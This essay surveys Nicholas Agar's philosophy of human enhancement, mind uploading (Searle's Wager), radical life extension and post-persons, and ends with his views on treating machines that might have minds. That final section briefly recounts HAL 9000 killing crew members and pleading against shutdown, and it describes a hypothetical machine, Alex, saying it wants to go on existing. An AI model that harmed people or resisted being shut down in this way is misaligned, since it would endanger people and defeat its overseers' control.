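# Nicholas Agar on machines that might have minds and on radical human enhancement

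## Agar's career and his case for limits on human enhancement

Nicholas Agar (born 1965) is a New Zealand philosopher who writes about what technology may do to people and how people should treat machines. He studied at the University of Auckland and Victoria University of Wellington and took his doctorate at the Australian National University. He taught at Victoria for many years before moving in 2022 to the University of Waikato, where he is Professor of Ethics. His first two books were *Life's Intrinsic Value* (2001) and *Perfect Copy* (2002), which is about cloning. He developed his case on human enhancement in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013, sometimes dated 2014). *The Sceptical Optimist* (2015), *How to be Human in the Digital Economy* (2019) and *How to Think about Progress* (2024, with Stuart Whatley and Dan Weijers) are about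 work and technological progress. *Dialogues on Human Enhancement* (2023) returns to the subject of enhancement.

Much of this work concerns how to act while a philosophical question stays open, so it helps to speak of credence, a degree of belief between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). One such question is whether a computer could think, a view called strong AI, or could only simulate thinking, as a computer model of a volcano simulates an eruption. The second view is called weak AI. The philosopher John Searle defended it in 1980 by imagining himself in a locked room, using an English rule book to choose which Chinese characters to hand out in reply to those that come in. People outside would take the room for a fluent speaker, but Searle understands no Chinese, and he thinks a computer running a program understands no more than he does. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011),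 Agar points out that someone with a credence of 0.8 that computers can think may argue vigorously for that view, but must still take the other 0.2 into account when making a choice.

### From parents' choices to the limits of the species

Eugenics, the project of improving human heredity, has a bad reputation largely because twentieth-century governments pursued it by coercion. In *Liberal Eugenics*, Agar argued that it could become defensible if parents made the choices and the state did little more than ban harmful modifications. He argued that parents may alter a future child's genes as long as the changes do not unduly limit the kinds of life the child could lead. A better memory, which is useful in almost any life, should pass that test more easily than a physique built for a single sport.

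Jamie Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, finds few warnings in Agar's 2004 book. Parents competing to give their children the "best" traits might make people more alike. Enhancement might also set the enhanced against everyone else, or allow a quiet racism or homophobia if parents selected against dark skin or genes that might influence homosexuality. Agar rejected the fear of conservative critics such as Leon Kass and Bill McKibben that enhancement would drain life of meaning. He argued that enhanced people would take up harder projects and make more complex art. He waited until the last chapter to call for precautions with untested technologies and to put the burden of proof on those who would re-engineer humanity.

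In *Humanity's End*, Agar made that burden of proof central and drew a distinction that the earlier book had not needed. He accepts moderate enhancement, which improves human abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for human beings. He rejects radical enhancement, which improves them to levels that greatly exceed what is now possible, and argues against it in both the book and his article *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010). In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) reports that Agar considers an enhancement radical if it takes someone dramatically beyond the intellect of Albert Einstein, the sprinting of Usain Bolt or the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who lived from 1875 to 1997. Genetic modification that gave an ordinary person the prowess of today's elite athletes would still count as moderate. A drug-assisted 100 metres in 9.2 seconds could count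 as either, but Agar's argument concerns clearly radical cases, such as a runner who could keep pace with a cheetah.

He calls its leading idea species-relativism: the value of some experiences and achievements depends on the species of the one who has them. The reconstruction in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) runs, slightly reordered, as follows:

1. Members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of existing that lack value for members of another.
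2. Radically enhanced beings would probably fall outside the human species.
3. So the lives that radical enhancement leads to, and the experiences in them, may have no value from a human point of view.
4. Human beings should act in ways that promote or honour their own values.
5. So human beings should not pursue radical enhancement.

Agar leaves step 4 unstated, but he needs it. Step 1 is a limited relativism. He does not think that moral truth varies between cultures, and he allows that different species may share some values; pain, for instance, may be bad for all of them. He also thinks a boundary between species is more likely to matter morally than a boundary between cultures. His argument depends heavily on this claim, because anyone told that posthuman life lacks value from a human standpoint can ask why we should not adopt a different standpoint.

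Step 2 is the weakest. Agar relies on biologists' usual definition of a species, a population whose members can breed with one another and not with outsiders, and he sees a good chance that radical enhancement would create reproductive barriers. Blackford replies that the barriers Agar describes are mostly psychological. People who never aged might prefer to marry each other, as rich people in Hollywood do, without leaving the human breeding population. Bostrom had already questioned the idea of two separate species in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He thought a continuum more likely, with enhanced and unenhanced people overlapping. Bronstein adds that breeding may be a poor test in a future where most reproduction happens in a petri dish, and suggests defining a species by shared social reproduction, the joint work of carrying on a way of life.

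Agar probably does not need this step. As Blackford notes, his main worries about particular enhancements do not depend on it. A very long-lived person might drift away from the people and causes she now loves even if she went on having babies with ordinary humans. Falao (2016), in *From Humanity to Posthumanity*, objects instead that the argument is circular, since the fact that we are human does not oblige us to stay human. That would be decisive if Agar valued humanity merely because we happen to have it. But he grants that people really do want longer lives and greater powers, and fears that enhancement would serve those wants at the expense of other things that human beings value. This claim about a trade-off is not circular, but it does require a convincing account of the losses.

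Agar has less to prove at this stage because he puts the burden of proof on his opponents. When an argument concerns what may happen, one would ordinarily weigh the possible losses against the possible gains. Agar instead adopts a precautionary rule that where the outcome is unknown and possibly bad, we should assume the worst and deal with it before going ahead. Advocates of radical enhancement must show, in words that Bronstein quotes, that their favoured scenarios are "not only possible but also very probable". Philosophical Disquisitions, drawing on the philosopher Neil Manson, divides any such rule into three parts: what counts as damage, how firmly we must know that the activity leads to it, and what remedy follows. For Agar, the damage is the loss of things human beings properly value, and the remedy is to hold off. The difficulty is in deciding how firmly we must know. If a bare possibility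 of harm is enough to rule out enhancement, it is also enough to rule out abstaining, since a world without vastly cleverer scientists might fail to stop a plague that they would have stopped. The rule therefore needs some threshold of likelihood, which brings back much of the ordinary weighing of losses against gains.

Bronstein also thinks the 2010 book calls some of the 2004 arguments into question. Agar now admires "mere humanity" (how people face adversity, their stable identities, their long relationships) in terms close to those of Kass and Francis Fukuyama, whom he had earlier attacked. The distinction of degree partly resolves this conflict, since one can let parents choose within the human range and still object to going far beyond it. But Agar's earlier answer about meaning set no upper limit. If slightly cleverer people can find meaning in slightly harder projects, vastly cleverer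 people should find it in vastly harder ones, unless something changes at the edge of the human range.

### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Before Agar's book appeared, Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, had argued for a more favorable view of radical enhancement. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity, in health, intellect or emotion, far above anything a current human being could reach without new technology. This is roughly the kind of being that radical enhancement would produce. He defends two theses: some posthuman ways of being would be very good, and for most people now alive it *could* be very good to become posthuman. He sets aside feasibility, cost, risk and the effects on society.

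Bostrom's main argument extends a trend. Extra ability does not seem to lose value for people who already have a lot of it, whereas a hundred dollars means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper. Musically gifted people are usually keener to improve their music than people with no ear for it, and Bostrom suspects this would hold even without fame or money. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if every gain were worth having up to the present human maximum and worthless just past it. He admits that his evidence on intellect is anecdotal, but he has more on health, including a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, of whom 40.8 percent would not give up any time in their current state for a shorter life in excellent health. He thinks very old people judge the value of extra years better than the young do and, by analogy, that very able people are better judges of extra ability.

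He also argues from ignorance. The range of lives open to posthumans is far larger than the range open to us, and we have seen none of it. He compares us to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley, and asks why anyone would suppose that all the best land lies inside it. This argument shows at most that good posthuman lives probably exist. It doesn't help us find them or tell them from the bad ones, which is the problem Agar's precautionary demand addresses.

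Bostrom comes closest to species-relativism when he considers the objection that a good human life makes sense only within a human way of life. The objector says that becoming posthuman would do a human being no more good than becoming a rhododendron would do a clover. Bostrom answers that plants have needs only in a metaphorical sense, whereas people have interests that depend partly on what they care about. Many of those interests are also conditional. You have reason to sleep as long as you need sleep, but that is no reason to refuse to become someone who doesn't need it. Sleep may be too easy an example, because hardly anyone values it as more than a need. Love for one's children looks different. A parent may have a strong reason not to become someone who lacks that love, even if the new person would never miss it. Bostrom concedes that individuals can have such unconditional interests,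 but he denies that human nature gives them to all of us, because too much of human nature deserves no respect.

Both sides use chimpanzees as an example. Bronstein, who agrees with Agar here, looks ahead to a possible future change, noting that few humans take joy in picking lice out of each other's hair and doubting that posthumans would care any more for our pleasures. Bostrom's 2005 paper uses the same example to argue the opposite. Looking back on a change that has already happened, Bostrom says that if our ancestors had thought like Kass, we would still be picking lice.

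### Transformative change

*Truly Human Enhancement* is largely about which of those two standpoints should count. Agar defines a transformative change as one that causes and warrants a large shift in how a person values their own experiences, beliefs or achievements. His main illustration is the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, which Leonard Fleck describes in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Aliens take over people's minds and bodies as they sleep. The victims wake with their own memories but the aliens' values. They no longer experience love, ambition, desire or faith, nor rejection or frustration. The new beings find life enormously better, cooperate easily, and set about converting everyone else.

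Someone in that town who is fighting to stay awake can correctly predict that by morning she will be content and glad of the change. Agar argues that this prediction gives her no good reason to close her eyes, because her future approval will come from values that the change itself gives her. McBain's (2014) *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"* explains that Agar calls many such changes "rationally irreversible" because afterwards the person may no longer be able to see that the change was a mistake.

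This defeats one common argument for radical enhancement, that the enhanced will be glad of it. It does not settle whether radical enhancement is more like the Body Snatchers or like growing up. Agar accepts that growing up is both transformative and good. Bostrom rests much of his case on the comparison, asking why we should stop at adult capacities when nobody thinks it a misfortune for a child to acquire them.

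Agar's answer sets the limit on enhancement that *Liberal Eugenics* lacked. He separates external goods, the results that a capacity brings, from internal goods, which come only from having and using the capacity. A stronger intellect keeps producing more external goods, such as cures for cancer. He argues that internal goods rise with enhancement up to a point and then decline. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, held 700,000 games in memory and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. A player with that memory and processing power on a brain chip could compete with Deep Blue on equal terms, but would lose the internal goods that Kasparov got from developing his talent over many years.

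Agar explains the decline through simulation theory, the view that we understand other people by running something like their mental processes in our own minds. In an example McBain relays, anyone who has kicked a ball can get some idea of what the footballer Lionel Messi experiences. Nobody can do this for "Super-Robo-Messi", and as we lose the ability to imagine the experience, the achievement loses its value for us. Agar therefore judges enhancements by an "anthropocentric ideal", which measures them against human standards, and rejects the "objective ideal", which holds that a bigger increase in a capacity is always worth more.

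Agar's argument is weakest in its use of the phrase *for us*. Simulation theory may explain why ordinary people would get little from watching Super-Robo-Messi, but it does not show that Super-Robo-Messi would get little from playing, especially against equals. Bostrom expressly assumes a society of posthumans with challenges suited to their abilities. Agar can reply that the person deciding is still an ordinary human and has to use the standards she has. That reply is consistent, but it depends almost entirely on her present standards being good ones.

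Fleck objects to this argument. The film dates from the height of American anti-Communism, when many people saw converts to Communism as brainwashed. Romans could have seen the early Christians the same way, and Southern segregationists saw the civil rights movement as a threat to their deepest values. All of them could have said, truthfully, that the change would alter the standards by which people later judged it. Fleck wonders whether Agar is in a similar position. Agar's definition includes the word *warrants*, so he is not defending whatever values people happen to hold. But he needs a further argument about which values deserve protection to distinguish the parent who fears losing love from the segregationist who fears losing segregation. The idea of transformative change alone does not provide that argument.

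Blackford's reply is gentler but probably stronger. He agrees that we have to choose by our present values, since he doubts that any others have authority over us. But our present values already include some openness to change, even in the values themselves. People have children, join the army or train as doctors knowing that they will come to care about different things. Agar could treat a change of values as a loss in itself only if people valued keeping their values fixed, and most don't.

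Blackford does concede that choosing radical enhancement is "doubly unknown", because it would transform the chooser in a way that no one has yet observed. People who train as doctors have already met doctors, but nobody has met a radically enhanced person. He borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiring to a role one can partly see and setting off on an open-ended adventure, and puts radical enhancement among the riskier adventures. He concludes that moderate enhancement should come first, with pauses to take stock on the way to radical enhancement. For the near future this is close to Agar's own advice, though they differ over whether to stop at moderate enhancement.

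It is hard to say where Agar would stop. His positive case for moderate enhancement rests on the claim that genetic and environmental improvements do not differ morally in principle. Genes are not inherently riskier, less fair or more threatening to our humanity than schooling is, so he judges an enhancement by how far it goes, not how it works. This fits with *Liberal Eugenics*, but McBain finds the defence unsatisfying because it leaves the limits of moderate enhancement unclear. Agar defines both moderate and radical enhancement by what is *now* possible for human beings, so each moderately enhanced generation would raise the limit for the next. Enough moderate steps could add up to a change that Agar would reject if it were made all at once. Falao thinks Agar could accept such change if it came gradually over many generations, since it would carry less danger of alienation. Agar could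 instead keep measuring enhancement against today's human beings, but later generations would then have to judge themselves by standards they had outgrown.

Agar left such questions open in *Dialogues on Human Enhancement* (2023), which ends without a single conclusion. Routledge published the book on 14 September 2023 with a 2024 copyright date, so both years appear in citations. It starts from the case of He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist behind the first gene-edited babies. Olen, who thinks there can never be too much enhancement, debates the bioconservative Winston and the moderate Eugenie, with a philosopher named Sophie presiding. In later essays Agar asks whether a "human enhancement capitalism" will follow the decline of surveillance capitalism, and what risks volunteers may have to take to speed up anti-ageing science.

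## Mind uploading, thousand-year lives and beings of higher moral status

Mind uploading means copying a person's whole psychology into a computer, usually with the loss of the biological brain. Nobody can do it yet. Its best-known advocate, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, predicted in 2005 that computers would match human thought by 2029 and then far exceed it. In Agar's account of Kurzweil's argument, signals travel at 100 metres a second in a brain and at 300 million in a computer, so an electronic copy of a brain would think thousands to millions of times faster than the original. The copy would also keep improving at the accelerating rate that Kurzweil ascribes to all technology, while biological brains would improve only through evolution. Kurzweil expects machine minds eventually to turn all the matter in the universe into something that thinks.

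Agar has an argument against uploading that doesn't depend on species-relativism or on settling whether computers can think. He calls it Searle's Wager, after the inventor of the Chinese room, and concludes that even someone who is fairly sure uploading works should refuse it.

### Searle's Wager

Suppose that the procedure destroys the brain. You can upload or refuse, and either Kurzweil or Searle may be right about computers, so there are four possible outcomes:

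| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is you, and it thinks | Searle is right: the upload cannot think |
|---|---|---|
| **You refuse** | You live, with whatever enhancements a biological brain allows, but miss much larger ones | You live, with the same enhancements, and avoid death |
| **You upload** | You live longer, free of disease and with a far greater intellect | You die, and a machine without consciousness replaces you |

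Agar models his argument on Pascal's Wager. Blaise Pascal argued that doubters should try to believe in God, because believers will spend eternity in paradise if they are right. An infinite reward is worth pursuing at any probability above zero, so Pascal did not need to ask how likely God's existence was. Agar does not endorse that argument. His own wager involves only finite gains and losses, so he has to show that Searle has a reasonable chance of being right. But he avoids a standard objection to Pascal, that some other god might punish belief, because a person either survives uploading or doesn't.

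Sebastian Gäb (2023) points out in *Should You Upload Your Mind?* that even a conscious upload with all your memories might be someone else. This strengthens Agar's case, because you might not survive uploading even if computers can think. Someone who is 80 percent confident that computers can think, and 70 percent confident that a thinking upload would be her, should be only 56 percent confident that she would survive.

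Replacing the brain piece by piece would be safer if you could notice your mind fading and stop. Agar is happy for people to replace peripheral parts, such as those that process vision, but he doubts that they would notice the loss of anything more central. If a chip took over your arithmetic, you would still find yourself aware of the answer 25 when someone asked for 5 times 5, whether the chip was thinking or merely passing on results. He compares this to Alzheimer's disease, with an electronic assistant supplying names the sufferer has forgotten. The sufferer probably knows about the assistant, but someone with the implants might have no idea that her mind was shrinking. Asking people who had already uploaded would not help, because they would insist that they were conscious even if Searle were right and they were not.

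The wager rests on two premises. Agar holds that death is worst for people who already expect long, healthy lives, and he thinks the people offered uploading will expect such lives. He also holds that the extra gains from uploading will matter less to these people than the size of the gains suggests.

A simple calculation, which is not Agar's, shows how much the argument depends on each premise. Suppose death has a value of 0, a long biological life a value of 1, and a successful upload a value of *V*. If *p* is your credence that uploading works, then uploading has an expected value of *p* × *V*, while refusing gives you 1 either way. Uploading has the higher expected value only if *V* is greater than 1/*p*. At Agar's figure of 80 percent, a successful upload must be more than 1.25 times as good as staying biological, but at 99 percent it need be only about 1.01 times as good.

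Kurzweil promises far more than a 25 percent improvement. If an uploaded life were ten times as good, uploading would be worth the gamble for anyone who put the chance of success above 10 percent. So the argument depends heavily on its premise about gains.

Agar supports that premise by comparing two lottery tickets. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, though the average payout is $100,000 for both, because the first million buys most of what they want. Likewise, even modest enhancements would let people live much longer, escape disease, learn languages easily and play better bridge. Few people now have desires that only a millionfold increase in intelligence could satisfy.

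He adds that *V* might fall below 1, because a vastly expanded intellect might stop people caring about what they now love most, such as their children. Ben Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, thinks this worry has some force for radical cognitive enhancement, though he would base it on what matters to each individual rather than on what is typical of the species. But he finds Agar too pessimistic, because a woman who outgrew Bach would probably still love music and could go on sharing it with a partner whose mind had grown as much as hers.

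### Levy's objections and Agar's reply

In *Humanity's End*, Agar wrote that the wager against uploading required only a nonzero probability that Searle was right. Neil Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objected that a rule against any action that might cause death would forbid almost everything. It would rule out crossing the road, and also the brain implants that Agar accepts, because replacing even part of a brain might end consciousness. Levy also thought that uploading was less likely to kill than Agar supposed.

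Levy's other main objection concerns what people would gain from uploading. In an account of the debate for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher John Danaher explains it with a choice between a certain £1 million and a 1 percent chance of £150 million. Most people would take the certain million, but a multimillionaire might well gamble, because another million would change nothing. The people who are eventually offered uploading will resemble the multimillionaire, since they will already have long lives and improved minds. Levy accused Agar of imagining these future people when he counts what they would lose by dying, but relying on the desires of people today when he counts what uploading would add.

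This objection seriously weakens the lottery analogy. Agar anticipated part of it. He conceded that a billionaire might prefer the larger prize, but answered that *we* cannot adopt the standpoint of someone already superintelligent. That is true, but it does not answer the objection, because we will not be the ones choosing.

Agar answered Levy in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). According to Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), he conceded that a bare possibility of death was not enough and that the risk had to cross some reasonable threshold. This was a small concession, because Agar's 2011 article had already made the same point about finite rewards, and Danaher, writing for the IEET, says he had always taken the wager to be about such thresholds.

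To show that the risk is high enough, Agar appeals to epistemic modesty, the principle that you should take seriously that you may be wrong when equally well-informed, sincere people disagree with you. Searle is sincere and knows the same facts as his critics. No experiment can settle the matter, except perhaps for the person who uploads, who has to take the risk to find out. The claim that computers can think also draws support from other disputed views, such as physicalism, which holds that everything is physical. Agar is a physicalist, but he thinks that his doubts about physicalism should also lower his confidence that computers can think.

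In response to Agar's article, a commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that if Agar may bring in an undetectable risk that uploading destroys the mind, his opponents may bring in an undetectable risk that *not* uploading destroys it. Epistemic modesty also helps here, because Agar can answer that informed people sincerely believe Searle's conclusion, while nobody believes the invented alternative. But the principle doesn't determine whether Searle's view should be assigned a probability of 20 percent or 2 percent, and Agar did not propose a minimum in his reply.

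Agar instead imagines an all-knowing being who invites you to bet on your philosophical commitments. You win a little money if they are true and die if they are false. Agar is confident of physicalism but would not bet his life on it. Danaher objects that this merely restates the wager in a more general form. The small prize is also a problem, because refusing to risk your life for a little money shows that you are less than certain, but not that you should refuse the same risk for a far better life.

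Agar also questioned the gains from uploading, arguing that if uploaded minds merge and spread as Kurzweil imagines, people might lose much of their individuality and end up with values alien to their own. Danaher sees some merit in this and asks what a more modest upload would offer that an enhanced biological life would not. The wager therefore gives a healthy person with strong attachments a good reason to be wary. It does not support Agar's harsher conclusion that only irrational people will upload, because someone who wants a vastly greater intellect enough to accept the risk has made no obvious mistake.

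### Longevity escape velocity

The claim that these people will have so much to lose depends on the work of Aubrey de Grey, a computer scientist turned gerontologist. De Grey predicts a point, which he calls longevity escape velocity, at which new treatments add more years to people's lives than researchers take to develop them. He thinks that people who are alive then and can get the treatments could live for a thousand years, even if doctors have not yet cured every disease of old age.

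Without this, the wager can favor uploading. Someone with a month to live gives up very little by uploading. If that month is worth 0.01 on the earlier scale, then at 80 percent confidence uploading is the better choice if a successful upload is worth more than 0.0125. Gäb likewise concludes that a dying patient should probably upload even though she does not know whether she will survive, because she has nothing to lose. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for the terminally ill.

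He expects few of them to face the choice, because uploading requires a complete science of the brain and a way to turn all its workings into computation, whereas escape velocity requires only steady medical progress. Michael Hauskeller called Agar's reliance on life extension "curiously techno-optimistic" for a critic of radical enhancement. But Agar claims only that escape velocity will probably come before uploading, and someone could believe that while doubting that either will come soon.

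Danaher's better objection is that a dying person will either have life-extending treatments or not, and one who lacks them gains nothing from the fact that they once seemed likely to arrive before uploading. Agar might mean that a dying person should take a treatment that adds a few years and wait for the next one. Danaher thinks this reading would make more sense of the argument but finds no support for it in Agar's text. Even then, a few extra months might be worth less than a good chance of surviving as an upload. The likely order of the two technologies matters more to the people now deciding which research to fund.

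### The case against very long lives

Agar uses long biological lives as the safe alternative to uploading, yet he also opposes radical life extension. These positions are consistent if he is talking about what future people will prefer once the treatments exist, but he has to explain why we should not want those treatments now. In *Who Wants to Live Forever?* (2011), Agar finds de Grey's science fairly plausible and dismisses the familiar worry about boredom, because a life that eventually grew dull could still be worth extending well beyond its present length. De Grey imagines someone working as a journalist for 40 years, retiring for 20, then retraining as a rock star. Agar doubts that people with such long lives would go on living as healthy young adults do today.

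His reason is that people would be too afraid of accidents. With ageing cured, accidents would be the main cause of death, and each fatal one would take away centuries of life. Agar predicts that people would give up climbing, skiing and swimming in the sea, and "retreat from the world" into virtual substitutes. They would lose direct contact with the things and people that give life much of its meaning. Even driving to the cinema would seem reckless. He reckons that the film would have to be more than a hundred times better for them than it is for us before they could decide to go as easily as we do.

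Aveek Bhattacharya and Simpson (2014), in *Life in Over-abundance*, reply that people do not treat small risks this way. If they did, the young would be the most cautious because they have the most years to lose, but surveys show that people become less willing to take risks as they age. Most drivers ignore the chance of a fatal crash. Bhattacharya and Simpson also deny that perfectly rational people would stay at home. People with longer lives would need a proportionally better film to justify the trip only if it were barely worth the risk today, but for most of us its benefits far outweigh the danger.

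Both sides seem partly right, judging by some invented but plausible numbers. Suppose the drive carries a one-in-ten-million chance of death. For someone with 50 years left, the average loss is less than three minutes of life. For someone with 1,000 years left, it is about 53 minutes, which is noticeable but might still be worth it for a good evening out. Flying a microlight is much more dangerous, so Agar's prediction is more convincing there.

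Bhattacharya and Simpson add that anyone made miserable by fear could stop the treatments, which would probably have to be repeated regularly. That is less reassuring, since someone terrified of death is unlikely to choose to age. Agar's prediction also creates a problem for his wager, because a mind in a computer could presumably keep backups. If people with a thousand years to lose fear accidents as much as he expects, that protection could make uploading considerably more attractive to them.

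In *The High Price of Long Life*, Agar (2012) also warns that anti-ageing trials would put great pressure on the rules that protect human subjects. People with Alzheimer's may reasonably accept a risky drug, but to prove that a treatment extends healthy life, researchers must test it on healthy people. De Grey, for example, proposes stopping cells from lengthening their telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, so that cancers cannot keep growing. Those who hope to live for a thousand years have the most to lose in such a trial, and Agar suspects that they would pay poor people to take the risk for them.

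*Is Longevity Research Inherently Immoral?*, a reply in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that much of the testing could take place within cancer research, where patients have good reason to volunteer. It also notes that rich people already pay for a supplement meant to lengthen telomeres. Human trials of anti-ageing treatments have since begun, according to *The Ethics of Anti-Aging Clinical Trials*. Agar's concern is a good reason to regulate these trials strictly. It would count against life extension itself only if there were no fair way to test the treatments.

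### Post-persons

Someone could also upload a copy and keep the original brain, which removes the risk of dying in the process. Agar still objects, because he sees little chance of a stable social bargain between ordinary people and uploads whose powers grow exponentially. The transhumanist James Hughes hopes that democracies could guarantee equal treatment to every person, however enhanced. Agar's work on moral status raises the deeper difficulty that some enhanced beings might be *entitled* to better treatment than we are.

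Agar uses the term "post-persons" for beings with a higher moral status than persons. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, which the *Journal of Medical Ethics* printed in 2013, Agar (2012) argues that post-persons are possible and that creating them would be wrong. His main opponent on whether they are possible is the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who treats personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer to them is a person. In Buchanan's view, reasoning better does not give someone a higher status, just as clever people do not now count for more than others.

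Agar replies that there may be more than one threshold. A language school may put students with a wide range of ability in the same intermediate class and still have an advanced class. He also thinks that the protection persons enjoy has limits, so post-persons could have more of it. Following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, he accepts that it could be right to sacrifice a few nuclear workers to save a town.

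Buchanan also asks why nobody can describe what would qualify a being for this higher status. Agar answers that if the qualification is a mental capacity, anyone who fully understood it would already have it. He thinks we should defer to sincere beings who reason much better than we do, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999... equals 1. He argues that such beings would probably recognise a higher status, since we already know of three levels: rocks, which have none; sentient animals such as sheep; and persons. Because practical reasoning can improve without limit, he thinks there are probably levels above ours.

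Three cases are not much to generalise from, and they do not form a simple series. A sheep differs from a rock because it can feel, and a person differs from a sheep mainly because the person can reason. A higher level might depend on another kind of capacity, or there might be no such capacity. Agar's argument gives us reason to take the possibility of post-persons seriously, but calling them "likely" seems too strong.

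His moral objection assumes that post-persons would behave perfectly. We allow painful experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, but not on unwilling people, even when the benefits would be great. Agar thinks this may be because persons have the highest moral status of anyone involved. Post-persons would have a higher status than ours, so they could be justified in experimenting on us to cure their own illnesses. He calls such cases "supreme opportunities" and expects them to be much more common than emergencies in which someone must die to save many others. We would probably not share in the benefits, since nobody puts a monkey with Parkinson's disease ahead of a human patient. We could not complain about how post-persons treated us, only about the earlier decision to create them. Because we have no duty to create them, Agar concludes that we should not.

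Thomas Douglas gives the best reply in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012). He accepts that post-persons are possible, but points out that humans often treat animals wrongly, whereas Agar's post-persons never treat anyone wrongly. How the monkeys fare now is therefore a poor guide to how we would fare alongside post-persons. We would need to know how monkeys would fare if people treated them exactly as morality required, which might include generous compensation for any harm. Agar does not discuss what morality would require.

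Douglas also argues that the harm might be worth causing. He imagines a world with animals but no persons, and a godlike observer who can add persons in a way that does the animals some harm. It is far from clear that adding them would be wrong, because their lives could be rich and fulfilling. The same might be true of post-persons, whose lives could be better still. If the post-persons began as ordinary people, enhancement would also benefit them by making it harder to justify sacrificing them.

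These points defeat Agar's claim that the lack of a duty to create post-persons settles the matter, since there can be good reasons to do something that is not a duty. He could still reply that Douglas's observer stands outside the world in question, whereas the people deciding whether to create post-persons would be giving up their own protection and that of others who had not agreed. This may entitle them to refuse out of justified concern for their own kind, but that is a different argument from Agar's claim that the result would be morally bad.

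## How to treat machines that might have minds

Machines that converse like people already exist, whereas post-persons may never exist. Informed people disagree about whether any of these machines has a mind. In *How to Treat Machines that Might Have Minds*, Agar (2019) asks how we should behave towards them while the disagreement lasts. He wrote a few years before chatbots became common, and his main example is HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

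Agar distinguishes a theoretical interest in whether a computer like HAL can think from a practical interest in how to treat it. He imagines a new argument, Q, which concludes that no computer can think. Someone with the theoretical interest checks whether Q is sound, while someone with the practical interest asks how much Q adds to the evidence she already had. If Q is only a tidier version of Searle's Chinese room, she might judge it sound and still be almost as confident as before that computers can think. She should also allow for better arguments that philosophers may find later. If she destroys an inconvenient computer because most experts now think it mindless, she risks doing something that those arguments would have persuaded her was wrong.

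The method comes from Agar's earlier work on moral theories. Peter Singer, who judges actions by their consequences, argues that anyone prepared to experiment on a monkey should be equally prepared to experiment on a human being with similar mental capacities. In *How to insure against utilitarian overconfidence*, Agar (2015) does not dispute this reasoning, but says that even people who accept it should refuse to act on it, just as sensible people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. This "moral insurance" makes sense only if the act would be very wrong according to other reasonable moral views, and if refraining sacrifices little by the standards of your own view. Researchers who use monkeys instead of people get a slightly worse model of human disease, which Agar considers a small loss.

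In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) rejects the idea behind such insurance. He denies that moral recklessness is a wrong, and thinks that trying to avoid it requires an unattractive motive, a concern with being moral rather than with whatever makes actions good or bad. This objection is stronger against the 2015 paper than against the advice about machines, since someone who spares a computer because it might suffer is worried about the computer rather than her own moral record.

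### Alex and Sam

In Agar's first thought experiment, you are a researcher who has built a machine called Alex. Over many days it has talked with you about a wide range of subjects, and its conversation is indistinguishable from a human being's. It reflects on what makes its existence meaningful and says it wants to go on existing. You plan to dismantle it and use some of the parts in a better model. Suppose you accept Q with a credence of .7, which leaves a credence of .3 that machines can think, and so that dismantling Alex is morally equivalent to murder, or at least to reckless manslaughter. Agar compares you to a restaurateur who prepares ten plates of pasta, poisons three, and serves one at random. Serving the plate is wrong even though the diner will probably be fine.

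The comparison makes the choice look easier than it is, because the restaurateur has no good reason to serve poison, while the researcher has a good use for the parts. The risks also add up differently. A restaurateur who served all ten plates would poison three people, but a laboratory that dismantled ten copies of Alex would probably kill either ten beings with minds or none, because the same doubt applies to every copy. The average number of victims is the same, but one mistaken philosophical view could do harm on a very large scale.

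In the film, HAL has killed members of the crew and tried to kill the astronaut Dave Bowman, who then shuts it down while it pleads that it is afraid. Agar's complaint is only that Bowman should not be entirely unmoved. He does not claim that a machine's possible mind outweighs everything else.

In the second thought experiment, you meet Sam on a dating site, exchange messages for months and get on very well, then discover that Sam is an android with a computer for a brain. This time you believe, with a credence of .7, that Sam has a mind. Agar thinks the .3 chance that Sam has no mind is a good reason to end the relationship, because you might spend your life with something that could never feel anything for you. He asks how you would react if a private detective told you that your human partner was probably sincere, but that there was a .3 chance that they felt only contempt and indifference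 and were waiting to inherit your money. Agar suspects that many people would find this much doubt unacceptable.

Agar anticipates being accused of prejudice. The television series *Humans* presents a man's hesitation about dating an android as a kind of bigotry. Agar replies that racist beliefs are plainly false, whereas serious philosophers defend the view that computers cannot think. Each of us also has some evidence, from our own case, that a biological brain can produce feelings, and nobody has that kind of evidence about a computer. Agar says that if a scan revealed a computer in your partner's head, you should become less confident that their declarations of love come with loving feelings.

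That seems right about the evidence, but it doesn't follow that you should leave Sam. Suppose life without Sam has a value of 0 and a loving relationship has a value of 10. If your credence that Sam has a mind is .7, the possible gain is worth 7 on average. The possible loss outweighs it only if life with a mindless Sam would be worse than about −23, which is more than twice as far below 0 as the loving relationship is above it. The detective's story makes the loss look larger than it is, since a mindless Sam wouldn't feel contempt for you or be waiting for you to die. Some people would still put the loss that high, particularly if they could easily find someone else. Agar's argument is a stronger reason to avoid a lifelong commitment than to avoid a second date.

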